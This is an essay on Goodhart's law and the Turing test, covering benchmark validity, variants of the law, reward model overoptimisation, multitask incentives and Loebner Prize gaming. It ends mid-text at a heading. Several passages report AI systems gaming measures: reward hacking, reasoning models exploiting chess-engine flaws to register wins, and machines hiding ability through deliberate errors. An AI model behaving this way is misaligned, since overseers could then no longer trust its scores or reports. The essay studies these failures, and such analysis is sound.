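# Goodhart's Law and AI Benchmarks: Does Optimising for Human-Like Fluency Narrow the Pursuit of Intelligence?

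## The Turing test, benchmarks and Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the claim that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once people try to raise it. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about central banks. People have since applied it to school examinations, hospital statistics, citation counts and artificial intelligence (AI). Nobody can observe intelligence directly, so AI researchers use proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for a goal that is hard to measure. The most famous proxy is the Turing test, in which a judge, conversing by text, tries to tell a machine from a human. Researchers routinely compare AI systems using another proxy, the benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.

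Some philosophers and AI researchers think the Turing test and AI benchmarks turned from proxies for intelligence into targets. They think the field pursued fluency (producing language that reads as if a competent person wrote it, whether or not its content is right) and neglected other kinds of intelligence. Others think these measures guided the field well, and that skill with language carried over to other tasks.

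### The imitation game

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" and abandoned it within a paragraph. Answering it would first require definitions of "machine" and "think", and Turing thought it absurd to look for those in ordinary usage, which would amount to something like a Gallup poll. He replaced the question, which he later called "too meaningless to deserve discussion", with a game whose outcome people can observe.

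In the game, a man (A) and a woman (B) answer questions from an interrogator (C), who sits in a separate room, knows them only as X and Y, and has to say at the end which is which. A tries to make C answer wrongly, while B tries to help C, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. The answers are typed so that C can't judge by voice or handwriting. Then a machine takes A's place, and the question becomes whether C is wrong as often as before. Later in the paper Turing gave B's part to a man. Most people since have dropped the distinction between man and woman, and in what they call the Turing test, the judge has to pick out the machine.

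Turing saw two advantages in typed conversation. It separates intellectual capacities from physical ones, so a machine is not penalised for lacking skin or a voice, and it lets the interrogator raise almost any subject. The paper's sample questions include requests for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a chess move, and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The witness takes about thirty seconds over the sum and replies 105621, which is wrong by a hundred. Turing did not comment on the error, but he explained later in the paper that a machine programmed for the game would hide its ability at arithmetic by making deliberate mistakes, because its accuracy would otherwise expose it.

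Turing did not expect fluent talk to be enough to pass, however. He compared the game with a viva voce, an oral examination that shows whether a candidate understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion", and imagined an interrogator asking the author of a sonnet why "a spring day" would not do as well as "a summer's day". He also considered the objection that a machine might fail because it thinks in a way quite unlike a human. He thought this objection very strong, and answered only that it need not trouble us if a machine can play the game well. Failing the game is therefore much weaker evidence about whether a machine can think than passing it.

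Turing asked whether any imaginable digital computer would do well at the game, not whether the computers of 1950 would. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions.

### What a benchmark is

Suppose a group of researchers writes 1,000 school arithmetic word problems and publishes the questions but not the answers. Developers run their systems on the questions and send in the replies, and a short program compares each reply with the correct answer. A system that gets 840 right scores 84 per cent and ranks above a system with 79 per cent on a public table called the leaderboard. The test needs no human judge, and the score does not depend on whether the replies sound human.

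Turing's interrogator can ask anything, which makes the test hard to prepare for and its results hard to compare between judges. A benchmark's questions stay the same, so two laboratories can compare results a year apart. They can also prepare for those questions, which matters when the score is a target.

*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook on machine learning, traces benchmarking to the late 1980s, when researchers needed better ways to compare their methods. David Aha, then a graduate student, created a repository at UCI that made datasets widely available. Researchers split a dataset into a training part and a testing part, train models only on the first, and rank the learning algorithms by how well those models do on the second. The best-known example is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its competition, which ran from 2010 to 2017, became a showcase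 for deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers.

Researchers are supposed to use the test data only once, at the very end, but *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes how they reuse the same benchmark for years and choose each new experiment based on the last results.

Benchmark scores can also be hard to interpret. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) points out that a ruler measures length directly, whereas a benchmark measures something abstract, such as mathematical ability, through performance on particular questions. A score of 84 per cent on the word problems could reflect skill at arithmetic, skill at reading, or familiarity with the way textbooks phrase things. A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the ability it is said to measure, and benchmark designers have often given this little attention. *The Benchmark Trap* cites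 a review by Bean and colleagues in which more than half of the benchmarks used a contested definition of the ability in question or did not define it at all. For a little under half, the designers reported neither a rationale nor evidence that the benchmark measured what they intended.

A benchmark of that sort may be a poor measure even before anyone has tried to do well on it. Goodhart's law describes a different failure, in which a good measure becomes a poor one because people optimise for it.

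### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

Around 1970 Goodhart was at the Bank of England, estimating how much money people in Britain would want to hold at given levels of income and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank took this as one argument for lifting its direct controls on lending in 1971 and relying on interest rates instead. Within a couple of years the relationship had broken down, and the broad money stock was growing far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain.

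Critics blamed lax policy. Goodhart attributed much of it to the change of regime itself, because banks now competed for deposits by offering rates so high that some customers could arguably profit by borrowing money just to deposit it again. He also noticed that similar relationships were breaking down in most developed countries, and that the least reliable was almost always the one for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

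Goodhart stated his law in a half-joking footnote for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. He wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". Goodhart (2006) used the same wording three decades later, in an article on whether the law could explain euro-area inflation and criticism of the European Central Bank.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the best-known wording of Goodhart's law in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She credited the idea to Keith Hoskin, who had published much the same thought a year earlier. Her example was the upper second, a good but common class of British degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less it distinguishes one student from another.

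Strathern's version is catchier than Goodhart's and also bolder. Goodhart was talking about a relationship between quantities, which a government tries to exploit, and he said only that it will "tend" to collapse. Strathern's sentence covers any measure at all and has no "tend" in it. (Later writers have distinguished several variants of the law by how the failure comes about.)

The American psychologist Donald Campbell had been making a related point about social statistics since 1969. Campbell's law holds that the more weight officials give a number when they make decisions, the stronger the temptation to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to distort the activity they wanted to monitor. In one of his cases, contractors in Texarkana taught children who had fallen behind at school, for fees that depended on how much the children's test scores rose. The contractors taught them the answers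 to items on the final test. Campbell took such evidence seriously but admitted that most of it was anecdotal.

In *Transcendence*, the philosopher Marten Kaas (2023) gives the example of an untidy bedroom. The amount of clothing on the floor is a reasonable measure of how untidy the room is. But someone whose goal is a bare floor can glue the clothes to the walls and ceiling, and by that measure the room is now perfectly tidy. Kaas thinks the Turing test invites the same mistake of treating the measure, in this case passing the test, as the goal.

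### Three harms

The glued clothes illustrate loss of validity, where scores rise without the ability they stood for. People who apply Goodhart's law to AI often have other problems in mind as well. These may include lopsided ability, where systems become good at what researchers measure and stay weak at what they do not, or a narrowed agenda, where researchers stop working on approaches and abilities that the measures do not reward. Kaas, for instance, borrows the phrase "specialization drift" from the AI researcher José Hernández-Orallo, which covers both specialising in a single task and overfitting to a benchmark, meaning fitting a system to the quirks of particular test questions. One of these problems can easily occur without the others, as the arithmetic benchmark shows.

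Suppose the 1,000 questions and their answers leak onto the web, and developers train their next system on text that includes them, which is known as contamination. The new system scores 97 per cent on the benchmark but still only 84 per cent on newly written problems, so the benchmark has lost its validity. However, the system's other abilities may be improving, and researchers elsewhere may be trying as many different approaches as ever.

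Even if no test problems leak, the developers could spend a year on arithmetic and produce a system that gets 97 per cent on the fresh problems too but reads maps as badly as before. The score would accurately measure the system's arithmetic, but its abilities would be uneven. Kaas gives the real example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess at a superhuman level. Its results are good evidence of its chess ability, but it could not pass a Turing test.

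Finally, the research agenda can narrow even when every system in use is excellent and every score is valid. Suppose a training method improves arithmetic, map-reading and every other ability together, and its scores hold up on new questions. Because this method leads every leaderboard, students stop learning the alternatives, and nobody works on an approach that might have overtaken it in ten years.

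Whether a case counts as loss of validity or lopsided ability depends on what people claim the score shows. If they claim only that the benchmark measures arithmetic, bad map-reading is no objection. If a developer offers the 97 per cent as evidence of general intelligence, bad map-reading shows that general intelligence did not rise with the score, or rose by less. Arguments about the Turing test are especially prone to shifting between the narrow claim and the broad one, because some people read it as a test of conversation and others as a test of thinking.

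Strictly, Goodhart's law covers only loss of validity, the weakening of the link between a measure and what it is meant to track. It does not cover what else a system can do or what other researchers are working on. The second half of Campbell's law comes closer to the other two harms, but Campbell drew it from police departments, employment offices and schools, and whether it holds for AI laboratories is an empirical question.

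A critic who claims that targeting fluency made AI lopsided has to show that developers did aim at fluency and that the resulting skill brings little improvement at other kinds of task. The claim that it narrowed the research agenda requires historical evidence of which lines of research shrank, and whether they shrank because they did not raise benchmark scores or because they were not working. A leaked test set is not evidence for either claim.

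### The question and the main answers

Some critics argue that optimising for human-like fluency narrows the pursuit of intelligence. They say the Turing test set AI research on the wrong path by making human conversation the model of intelligence. Koch and Peterson, as summarised in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), blame benchmark competition in general, which they think produced a scientific monoculture where the safest choice is to refine methods that already score well. *Position* (2026) makes the more moderate criticism that benchmarks are indispensable but researchers go wrong when they treat small gains on them as the main measure of their work's value.

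Defenders reply that benchmarks greatly helped the field. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson argues that without ImageNet and similar benchmarks, researchers might have taken many more years to embrace deep learning. Others defend the pursuit of language itself, arguing that skill with language turned out to be general, much as Turing's remark about almost any field of human endeavour would suggest.

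## How a measure fails once it is targeted

Goodhart's law does not explain why a measure stops tracking its goal once someone targets the measure. The reason matters because a cure for one kind of failure can be useless against another. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four kinds, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They have public policy partly in mind, so they call whoever relies on the measure "the regulator". In AI, the regulator could be a laboratory choosing between its own models, or an organisation that runs a leaderboard.

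All four are ways a measure can lose its validity. They don't explain why a developer might neglect abilities that nobody measures. Economists have a separate model for that, which they first applied to teachers and building contractors. In the examples below, the goal is intelligence and the proxy is fluency. The examples don't assume that developers ever used fluency this way, which is a historical question.

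### Regressional Goodhart

Anyone who selects for a high score also selects for the difference between the score and the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidates will include many people who can't play.

Suppose a laboratory has trained many systems and ranks them by how well their answers read. Ability makes answers read better, but so do things that have little to do with ability, such as the style of the training text or the tastes of the judges. Call all of that noise, so that score = ability + noise. If ability and noise are independent and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero, the expected ability of a system with score m is

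m × var(ability) / (var(ability) + var(noise)),

where var stands for variance, a measure of spread. The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from ability. If the two variances are equal, a score of 3 implies an ability of 1.5. If the noise has four times the variance of ability, the same score implies only 0.6.

This effect is fairly mild. The top-scoring system is still the best choice, though it tends to be worse than its score suggests. A laboratory that knows the variances can correct for this by shrinking every score towards the average, which is why *Embedded Agency* calls regressional Goodhart the easiest of the four types to beat. But Manheim and Garrabrant point out that nobody can avoid it altogether, because every inexact measure contains some noise.

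It also does the most damage at the top of the table, where people look first. In the equal-variance example, the correlation between score and ability is 0.71 across all systems, but only 0.31 among those that score above 3 (the top 1.7 per cent). A leaderboard can therefore separate strong systems from weak ones quite well but still be a poor guide to which of the top five is the most capable.

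In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove that when ability and noise are both normally distributed and ability varies more, the correlation between score and ability among the top scorers falls towards zero as the bar rises, while expected ability keeps growing. They call this case benign. The regressional effect alone therefore gives critics of fluency little support, because selecting the most fluent systems would still select more able ones, though less efficiently than the scores suggest.

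### Extremal Goodhart

Optimisation can also push a proxy beyond the range in which anyone has checked it against the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can fail. In the first, the regulator has learnt only an approximation of the relationship between proxy and goal, much as a gentle curve looks straight over a short stretch. In the second, the relationship itself changes past some point. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds above its design limit, so readings near that limit go with much more damage than the earlier data would suggest.

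*Embedded Agency* likens regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation. The regressional effect is present in ordinary data, so the regulator can estimate it. The regulator may get no warning of an extremal failure, because all the data come from the range where the proxy works.

Fluency is an obvious candidate for the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. Among people, talking well about a subject is decent evidence of understanding it, since few of us could discuss thermodynamics at length without having studied it. The oral examination to which Turing compared his game relies on this. But examiners trust this evidence because of their experience with people. A system that has learnt from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime lies well outside that experience, and it may or may not have become fluent by a route that bypasses understanding. The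 extremal variant is therefore a reason to distrust the human evidence when judging machines, but we can't infer from it which way the evidence misleads.

A measure can also fail while a system is in training. Developers often train a reward model, a program that learns from human judgements to score answers, and then train the language model to raise that score. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), high scores correlate with real quality at first. Strong optimisation then leads to types of answers that were rare in the reward model's training data, and superficial signs of quality dominate their scores. These signs might include a confident tone or a tidy layout.

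### Causal Goodhart

A proxy may be a good guide while people only observe it, but fail when they change it directly. In the simplest case, a teacher changes the grades on a report card. Grades normally reflect learning, but changing them doesn't teach the students anything. Similarly, a developer could have a second program polish the wording of every answer, which would make the answers read better without adding to the system's knowledge.

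*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a less obvious example. Suppose informative answers tend to be both longer and better. A reward model may then learn to treat length as a sign of quality. If developers select answers by its scores, they get longer answers that are no better, because length did not cause the quality.

Manheim and Garrabrant also discuss interventions on a shared cause, which need not have a bad result. They imagine two tests whose results correlate, partly because some pupils are better at taking tests. If a teacher trains everyone in test-taking, scores on both tests can rise, but the correlation between them will probably drop because the remaining differences between pupils have other causes.

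More and better training text might work in the same way for AI, by improving a system's knowledge and its prose together. If every developer used such text, all their systems would become more capable and more fluent, but fluency would be a worse guide to which system was most capable. A weaker correlation between fluency and capability therefore doesn't show that pursuing fluency was a mistake, because the pursuit may have made the systems more capable.

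### Adversarial Goodhart

In the cases so far, only the regulator acts. Often, other people also have goals and know what the regulator measures. In one version, which Manheim and Garrabrant associate with Campbell's law, somebody already wants something different from what the regulator wants and uses the known measure to get it.

In another version, called the cobra effect, the regulator creates the motive by offering a reward. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, about British authorities in colonial India who paid for dead cobras. In the story, some people bred cobras to collect the money, and India ended up with more cobras than before. Leaderboards similarly offer developers publicity and customers, which gives them a reason to look for anything that raises the score, whether or not it improves the system.

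The same act can be causal or adversarial depending on who performs it. In the causal case, a laboratory polishes its answers and is then misled by its own fluency ratings. In the adversarial case, a laboratory polishes its answers to climb somebody else's leaderboard, which misleads the people who run it. Better statistics may help the laboratory in the causal case, but an adversarial laboratory will look for a way round them.

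Turing designed the imitation game to be adversarial. He expected that a machine would do better at it by making deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, which would hide some of its ability. The interrogator, however, can drop a line of questioning that isn't working and try another. A fixed benchmark lacks this defence because its questions don't change in response to the answers.

The system itself can also be the adversary. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* described its own models as too weak for this but said later ones might be capable of it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) cites an experiment in which reasoning models told to beat a strong chess engine often exploited flaws in the software to register a win.

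### When harder optimisation backfires

In the regressional example, more selection always brought more ability because the normal distribution makes very large errors extremely rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, examined other kinds of error. They define the measure as the goal plus an error, keep only the candidates with the highest measured values, and ask what happens to the goal as they grow more selective. The answer depends mainly on how quickly the probability of extreme values falls in the tails of the distributions of the goal and the error.

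A system can reach a score of 10 through different combinations of ability and noise. If both are normal with a variance of one, an ability of 5 with a noise of 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as an ability of 0 with a noise of 10. Two fairly large values are far more likely than a single enormous one, so very high scores still contain a good deal of ability.

Now suppose ability and error both follow a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are much more common, with a probability density proportional to 1/x⁴. A split of 1 and 9 is then about 60 times as likely as 5 and 5. One of the two usually accounts for nearly the whole score, and it tends to be the one with the thicker tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if ability has the thicker tail, the measure becomes an excellent guide at the top. If the error does, the correlation between measure and goal among the top candidates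 turns negative.

They also consider cases in which the goal has an upper limit. When the error follows an exponential distribution, which has a thicker tail than the normal distribution, selection improves the goal for a while and then has no further effect, which they call weak Goodhart. When the error follows a power law, the goal improves, then falls sharply, and finally returns to the average that random selection would give. They use the term strong Goodhart for cases in which the correlation becomes negative, so that further optimisation does harm.

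A high initial correlation between measure and goal offers little protection in the power-law case. As a rough guide, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that with a correlation of 0.9, selecting fewer than the top half of candidates can be counterproductive. With 0.99, the limit is around the top 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require 0.99995. Few measures of anything as vague as intelligence could reach that correlation.

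El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrate the danger with a simulated recommendation algorithm, where the measure underestimates how addictive users find the content. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The setting that scored highest on the measure, with 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal, where another setting reached 56,539. They do not treat this toy model as strong evidence about real systems.

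*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examined two openly available reward models for language and found their scores broadly consistent with thin tails. In theory, if the models' errors also have thin tails and are independent of quality, optimisation should keep helping. Yet in earlier experiments with reward models, strong optimisation had made answers worse. Kwa and colleagues suspect this is because the errors are not independent of quality.

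One of their examples shows how much independence matters. In it, a reward model makes large errors about mediocre answers and none about very good or very bad ones. The errors average out to zero at each level of quality, and their tails are thin. Yet nearly all the highest scores go to mediocre answers, because only those can be greatly overrated. The same could happen with fluency if judges reliably recognise excellent answers but sometimes badly overrate smooth, mediocre ones.

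Maier and colleagues go further. They argue that nobody can write down exactly what they want from a general-purpose AI, so nobody can calculate the error in the proxy or find in advance the point where optimisation turns harmful. They think strong Goodhart is a plausible default for such systems, because errors can grow in any of the many respects that the proxy leaves out. They call for a limit on how hard developers optimise.

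The first half of this argument probably holds for intelligence, but the second half is more of a conjecture. A tail that can't be measured isn't necessarily thick, and the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested provide weak evidence against a thick tail. A flawed proxy can also be useful even if it has a breaking point. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, in a formal model, that a proxy which leads to disaster under unlimited optimisation can still bring an improvement if the optimiser's capabilities are limited enough.

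These results also apply better to some scores than to others. A benchmark score can't exceed 100 per cent, which limits the size of any error in it, but a preference rating, which is calculated from people's choices between two AI answers, has no maximum.

### Neglect of what nobody measures

A measure can be perfectly accurate and still do harm by drawing effort away from work it doesn't capture. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) developed the standard economic model of this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* while trying to explain why so many employees earn a fixed wage even when their employer could pay them by results.

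In their model, an employer wants a worker to do several things and can measure some of them better than others. The worker has limited attention, so more effort on one task makes effort on the others more costly. Paying for a measured result makes the worker try harder, but it also moves effort towards that result. Their main example is the proposal to pay teachers according to test scores. Its opponents feared that teachers would concentrate on basic skills and give up on curiosity, creative thinking, and spoken and written communication. (Language was on the neglected side in that case.)

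Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the harder an activity is to measure, the weaker the incentives should be for any activity that competes with it, and that sometimes it is best to offer no incentive at all. They consider a homeowner who can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not whether the builder is careful and helpful. If the job is worthless without care, and a bonus for punctuality would draw all the builder's effort to speed, the homeowner should pay a flat fee. Holmstrom (2018) goes further in a Nobel lecture, arguing that it is typically best to avoid strong incentives, and cites the Wells Fargo scandal, in which bonuses led some managers to sell phony accounts.

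The flat-fee result assumes that the builder will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus and divide it between tasks as the homeowner wants. AI developers don't fit this description well, because they compete for customers and investment. If a leaderboard were abolished, they might chase another narrow measure, such as sales.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the best bonus for a measured task depends partly on how it affects the unmeasured one. If effort on basic skills makes higher-order thinking harder to teach, the bonus should be smaller, and it can even be negative. If the two kinds of teaching support each other, the bonus should be larger. Transfer in AI resembles this second, more hopeful case, because training on one kind of task improves performance on another.

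An invented example gives a sense of how much transfer matters. A developer has one unit of effort, spends e of it on language and spends the remaining 1−e on other abilities. A share k of the language effort carries over to those other abilities. The total value of the system is

√e + √(1−e+ke),

where the square roots mean that each extra bit of effort brings less than the last. A developer who earns rewards only for language will set e to 1, which gives a total of 1 + √k.

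| Share that carries over (k) | Value if all effort goes to language | Best possible value | Effort on language at the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1.32 | 1.45 | 58% |
| 0.2 | 1.45 | 1.50 | 69% |
| 0.3 | 1.55 | 1.56 | 84% |
| 0.4 | 1.63 | 1.63 | 100% |

With no transfer, the narrow target loses 29 per cent of the achievable value. When a fifth of the effort carries over, the loss is under 4 per cent, and once k passes about 0.38 there is no loss. At that point the system is still lopsided, since the language term is 1 and the other term is 0.62, but no other division of the effort would have produced a higher total. Lopsided ability alone therefore does not prove that a target did harm.

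The threshold of 0.38 depends on how much the other abilities are worth, and rises to about 0.61 if they are worth twice as much as language. A single k also hides differences between those abilities, because training on language might help greatly with programming and hardly at all with handling objects. Only experiments can settle how much carries over in real systems. The example suggests that critics and defenders of language as a target could agree on everything in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model and disagree only about k.

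Neglect can also be invisible in the scores. An article in Education Next describes a hypothetical case in which every school spends three weeks on test preparation that builds few lasting skills. Differences in scores still match differences in achievement, because every school has wasted the same three weeks. Similarly, if all AI developers wasted the same effort on preparing for benchmarks, checking whether benchmark rankings agree with real ability would not reveal it.

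Researchers have begun to apply the multitask model to benchmarks. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) treats the questions in a benchmark as the tasks and their weights in the final score as the incentives. The loss to users then depends on how far each question's weight departs from its practical value, how much easier some questions are to improve on than others, and noise. Tests of AI agents, at least, leave developers considerable room to neglect untested skills. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) found that these tests concentrate on two skills that together cover less than 5 per cent of US employment.

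### Specialising without leaked questions

Truong, Wang and colleagues argue in *Strategic Evaluation* that preventing contamination, which gets much of the attention in discussions of benchmark gaming, would not be enough. A developer who knows that a benchmark covers algebra and English comprehension can train a model in those skills generally, without ever seeing a test question. The scores will be accurate, but skills the benchmark leaves out will suffer.

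They model this as a game between an evaluator and a developer. Many tasks matter to society, some more than others, and each player knows of only some of them. The evaluator wants good performance on all the tasks, weighted by importance, while the developer wants a high published score. The evaluator first announces how the scoring will work, and the developer then chooses a model. Performance on a task means true accuracy on that kind of problem, so the developer gains nothing from memorising questions.

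Truong and colleagues prove that if the evaluator does not know every task that matters, no fixed, published set of tasks can guarantee the best outcome for society. Their proof uses a worst case, in which one task missing from the set matters more than all the published ones together, and the model that does best on it does not get the top published score. This could happen with any fixed benchmark, but the theorem does not show how common it is or how far a typical benchmark falls short of the best outcome.

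Their remedy is for the evaluator to keep the tasks private and draw one at random. The developer's best strategy is then to do well on average across all the tasks that might come up, weighted by how likely each seems. These can include tasks the evaluator has never thought of, provided the developer thinks the evaluator might have. If the developer's expectations match society's priorities, the resulting model is also the best one for society. Otherwise, the possible loss grows with the mismatch.

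A score based on a single task is very noisy. Drawing more tasks reduces the noise but shows the developer more of what the evaluator tests, and this knowledge builds up over repeated rounds. With 400 possible tasks and ten drawn each round, Truong and colleagues' upper limit on the loss reaches half its maximum after 40 rounds. They therefore want evaluators to keep using user complaints, incident reports and audits to find gaps in their coverage, and to add tasks that fill them. The faster an evaluator does this, the more it can safely publish.

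Truong and colleagues tested these ideas in a simulation based on the results of 48 AI models on MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice benchmark. They reduced its questions to eight underlying skills and let the evaluator know only the tasks that involved four of them. Publishing a fixed set of tasks limited the system's overall value, no matter how many tasks the evaluator published. Random private testing came close to the best possible value, but only when the developer knew about most of the skills and had enough tasks to train on. Over repeated rounds, the loss kept growing unless the evaluator corrected its coverage, in which case the loss rose and then fell. Publishing everything and updating rarely was the worst combination, and they say many benchmarks do this by default.

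The remedy would be harder to put into practice. It depends on developers' beliefs about a hidden test, which are hard to observe, and outsiders cannot audit a private benchmark as they can a public one. Adding tasks is also slow. HELM, a well-known public evaluation project, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years. In the simulation, each model also has a fixed total amount of skill, so getting better at one thing always means getting worse at another. If training for the tested skills also improved the untested ones, a fixed public benchmark would do less damage than the simulation suggests.

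## The case that the Turing test set AI research on the wrong path

Kaas calls the Turing test a "paradigmatic example" of Goodhart's law at work in AI, although the test has no fixed list of questions and so should withstand the law better than most benchmarks do. Earlier critics complained that the test measures too little, or that imitating people is a poor goal for engineers. These complaints don't all support the same conclusion, and some remain more convincing than others.

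### Kaas's argument

For Kaas, the goal is a genuinely intelligent machine, and passing the Turing test is only evidence that somebody has built one. The test measures conversational intelligence, which Kaas regards as one kind among several. Programs can also do well by using shortcuts that need little intelligence of any kind. If researchers make passing their goal, they have a reason to look for these shortcuts, and a pass is no longer good evidence of intelligence.

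Kaas would keep the test and defends it as evidence that later findings can overturn. We infer that other people think from how they behave, and Kaas sees no good reason to hold machines to a stricter standard. But one short chat is very little evidence, so Kaas would prefer many long conversations on many subjects, much as DeepMind tested AlphaZero in a thousand games against the chess program Stockfish and then in further games from common human openings.

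The argument combines two complaints. The first is that conversation is only one kind of intelligence, so passing the test is little evidence of the other kinds. This complaint would hold even if nobody had ever tried to pass. The second is that a system can pass by using shortcuts. Goodhart's law applies only to the second complaint, because people look for shortcuts once passing becomes the goal.

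### How much can conversation test?

The philosopher James Moor (1976), in *An Analysis of the Turing Test*, rejected the complaint about scope long before Kaas made it. Moor accepted that evidence from outside the test could overturn the conclusion that a machine thinks, but denied that anyone needs such evidence to reach it. In a passage Kaas quotes, Moor called it "a misleading numbers game" to say that the Turing test is only one test. An interrogator can use conversation to examine a wide variety of activities, directly or indirectly.

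Keith Gunderson took the opposite view in 1964, comparing Turing to a salesman who calls a vacuum cleaner "all-purpose" when all it does is suck up dust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* gives what it calls the obvious reply, that holding a conversation takes memory, some arithmetic, an understanding of the rules of games, a rough knowledge of politics and much else, and that each of these skills has uses elsewhere. On this view, a machine that is startlingly good at the imitation game but bad at everything else is inconceivable.

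Robert French suggested asking people to rate pens as weapons and grand pianos as wheelbarrows. He thought such questions, which draw on knowledge people get from living in a body, made the test far too hard for any machine that had not lived a human life. But if they work, they also show that an interrogator can test for that knowledge through typed questions.

Kaas replies that the history of AI has shown that different abilities can come apart. Early researchers expected mathematics, logic and board games to be hard for machines, and seeing, moving and talking to be easy. For decades the reverse proved true. To describe what the Turing test misses, Kaas uses a classification by the roboticist Alan Winfield:

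- Morphological intelligence is the kind that a body gives its owner, such as the ability to move around sensibly.
- Swarm intelligence belongs to groups, as when ants together find a short route to food.
- Individual intelligence is the ability to respond to stimuli and, in some cases, to learn by trial and error.
- Social intelligence is the ability to learn from others by imitation or instruction.

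Kaas thinks a machine able to pass the Turing test would probably have some mixture of individual and social intelligence, but might have no morphological intelligence. A robot could show morphological intelligence in a "morphological Turing test", for example by getting through an obstacle course.

This classification supports Kaas less than it seems to. A single person doesn't have swarm intelligence either, so a machine's lack of it can't show that the machine thinks unlike a human. The lack of morphological intelligence matters if the goal is a machine that can do everything people do. It matters less to whether a machine thinks, since people who are completely paralysed can still think.

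AlphaZero, Kaas's main example of a separate ability, shows only that a machine can have some intelligence and still fail the Turing test, a point Turing accepted from the beginning. To show that passing the test proves little, Kaas would need a machine that converses well but can do hardly anything else, and in 2023 Kaas could offer this only as a possibility.

Moor's argument about range is therefore stronger, and Kaas nearly concedes it in a footnote allowing that the test may measure several kinds of intelligence. However, Kaas's caution is most justified for abilities that the test measures, in Moor's word, "indirectly". An interrogator can test chess directly by typing moves, but can test cycling only by asking about it, and someone who had read enough about bicycles could answer well without being able to ride one. Extremal Goodhart applies here, because a machine that has learnt from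 text may lack the practical skill that people who give such answers usually have.

Kaas's modest final position is that the Turing test is enough to conclude that a machine thinks, but that we should want more evidence before concluding that it thinks like a human. Moor, who agreed that further tests would be valuable, would hardly have objected.

Others have tried to supply such tests. Gary Marcus writes in Scientific American that he and two colleagues set out to find a single replacement for Turing's test but soon turned to several, because no single test measures athletic ability either. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022) reports 72,191 Turing-like trials covering three language tasks and three vision tasks, such as detecting objects and predicting where people look. The judges still had to tell humans from machines, so adding vision broadens the measure but doesn't address the objection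 to human likeness as the goal.

### ELIZA, PARRY and the Loebner Prize

The best evidence for Kaas's other complaint comes from programs written to seem human. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA (1966) imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly turns the patient's remarks into further questions. In that role, almost any ignorance is excusable. PARRY, which Kenneth Colby and colleagues built in the early 1970s, imitated a paranoid man, so an evasive or irrelevant answer fit the character.

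Both programs could convince people for a short time. Kaas thinks they show more about how readily people infer a mind than about how to build one, and points out that a serious interrogator would soon have exposed either one. They are the kind of shortcut Kaas's argument depends on, because they made the conversation less demanding instead of making the machine more capable.

In 1990 Hugh Loebner launched a competition that turned the Turing test into an explicit target. Judges conversed by text and gave an annual prize to the program that seemed most human. The first prize was $1,500, and Loebner reportedly set aside $100,000 for the first program to pass the full test. Because one program had to win each year, a program could earn money and publicity without coming close to passing.

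The results look much as Goodhart's law would predict. *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (Hayes and Ford, 1995) describes a winning program that sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then backspaced and corrected it at human typing speed. Some judges decided that a human contestant was a machine because she wrote long, well-constructed and informative paragraphs. Judges had also learnt from experience to recognise output that resembled ELIZA's, and many programs gave themselves away as soon as they produced any.

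These cases complicate the idea that the Turing test made fluency the target, because its best-known competition could penalise fluent, knowledgeable language. Good prose counted against the human contestant, and spelling mistakes helped the program. The competition rewarded seeming like an ordinary person at a keyboard, which at times meant being less fluent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this kind of gaming discredits the competitions but not the test itself, since everyone knew that the winners could not really pass. That is a fair defence of Turing's idea, but it is less useful for defending the test as a target, because developers can only aim at a test that somebody runs, with particular judges and a time limit. The more rigorous version that Kaas and the encyclopedia prefer would be expensive because it would need many long sessions with skilled interrogators.

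### Crosby's five criteria

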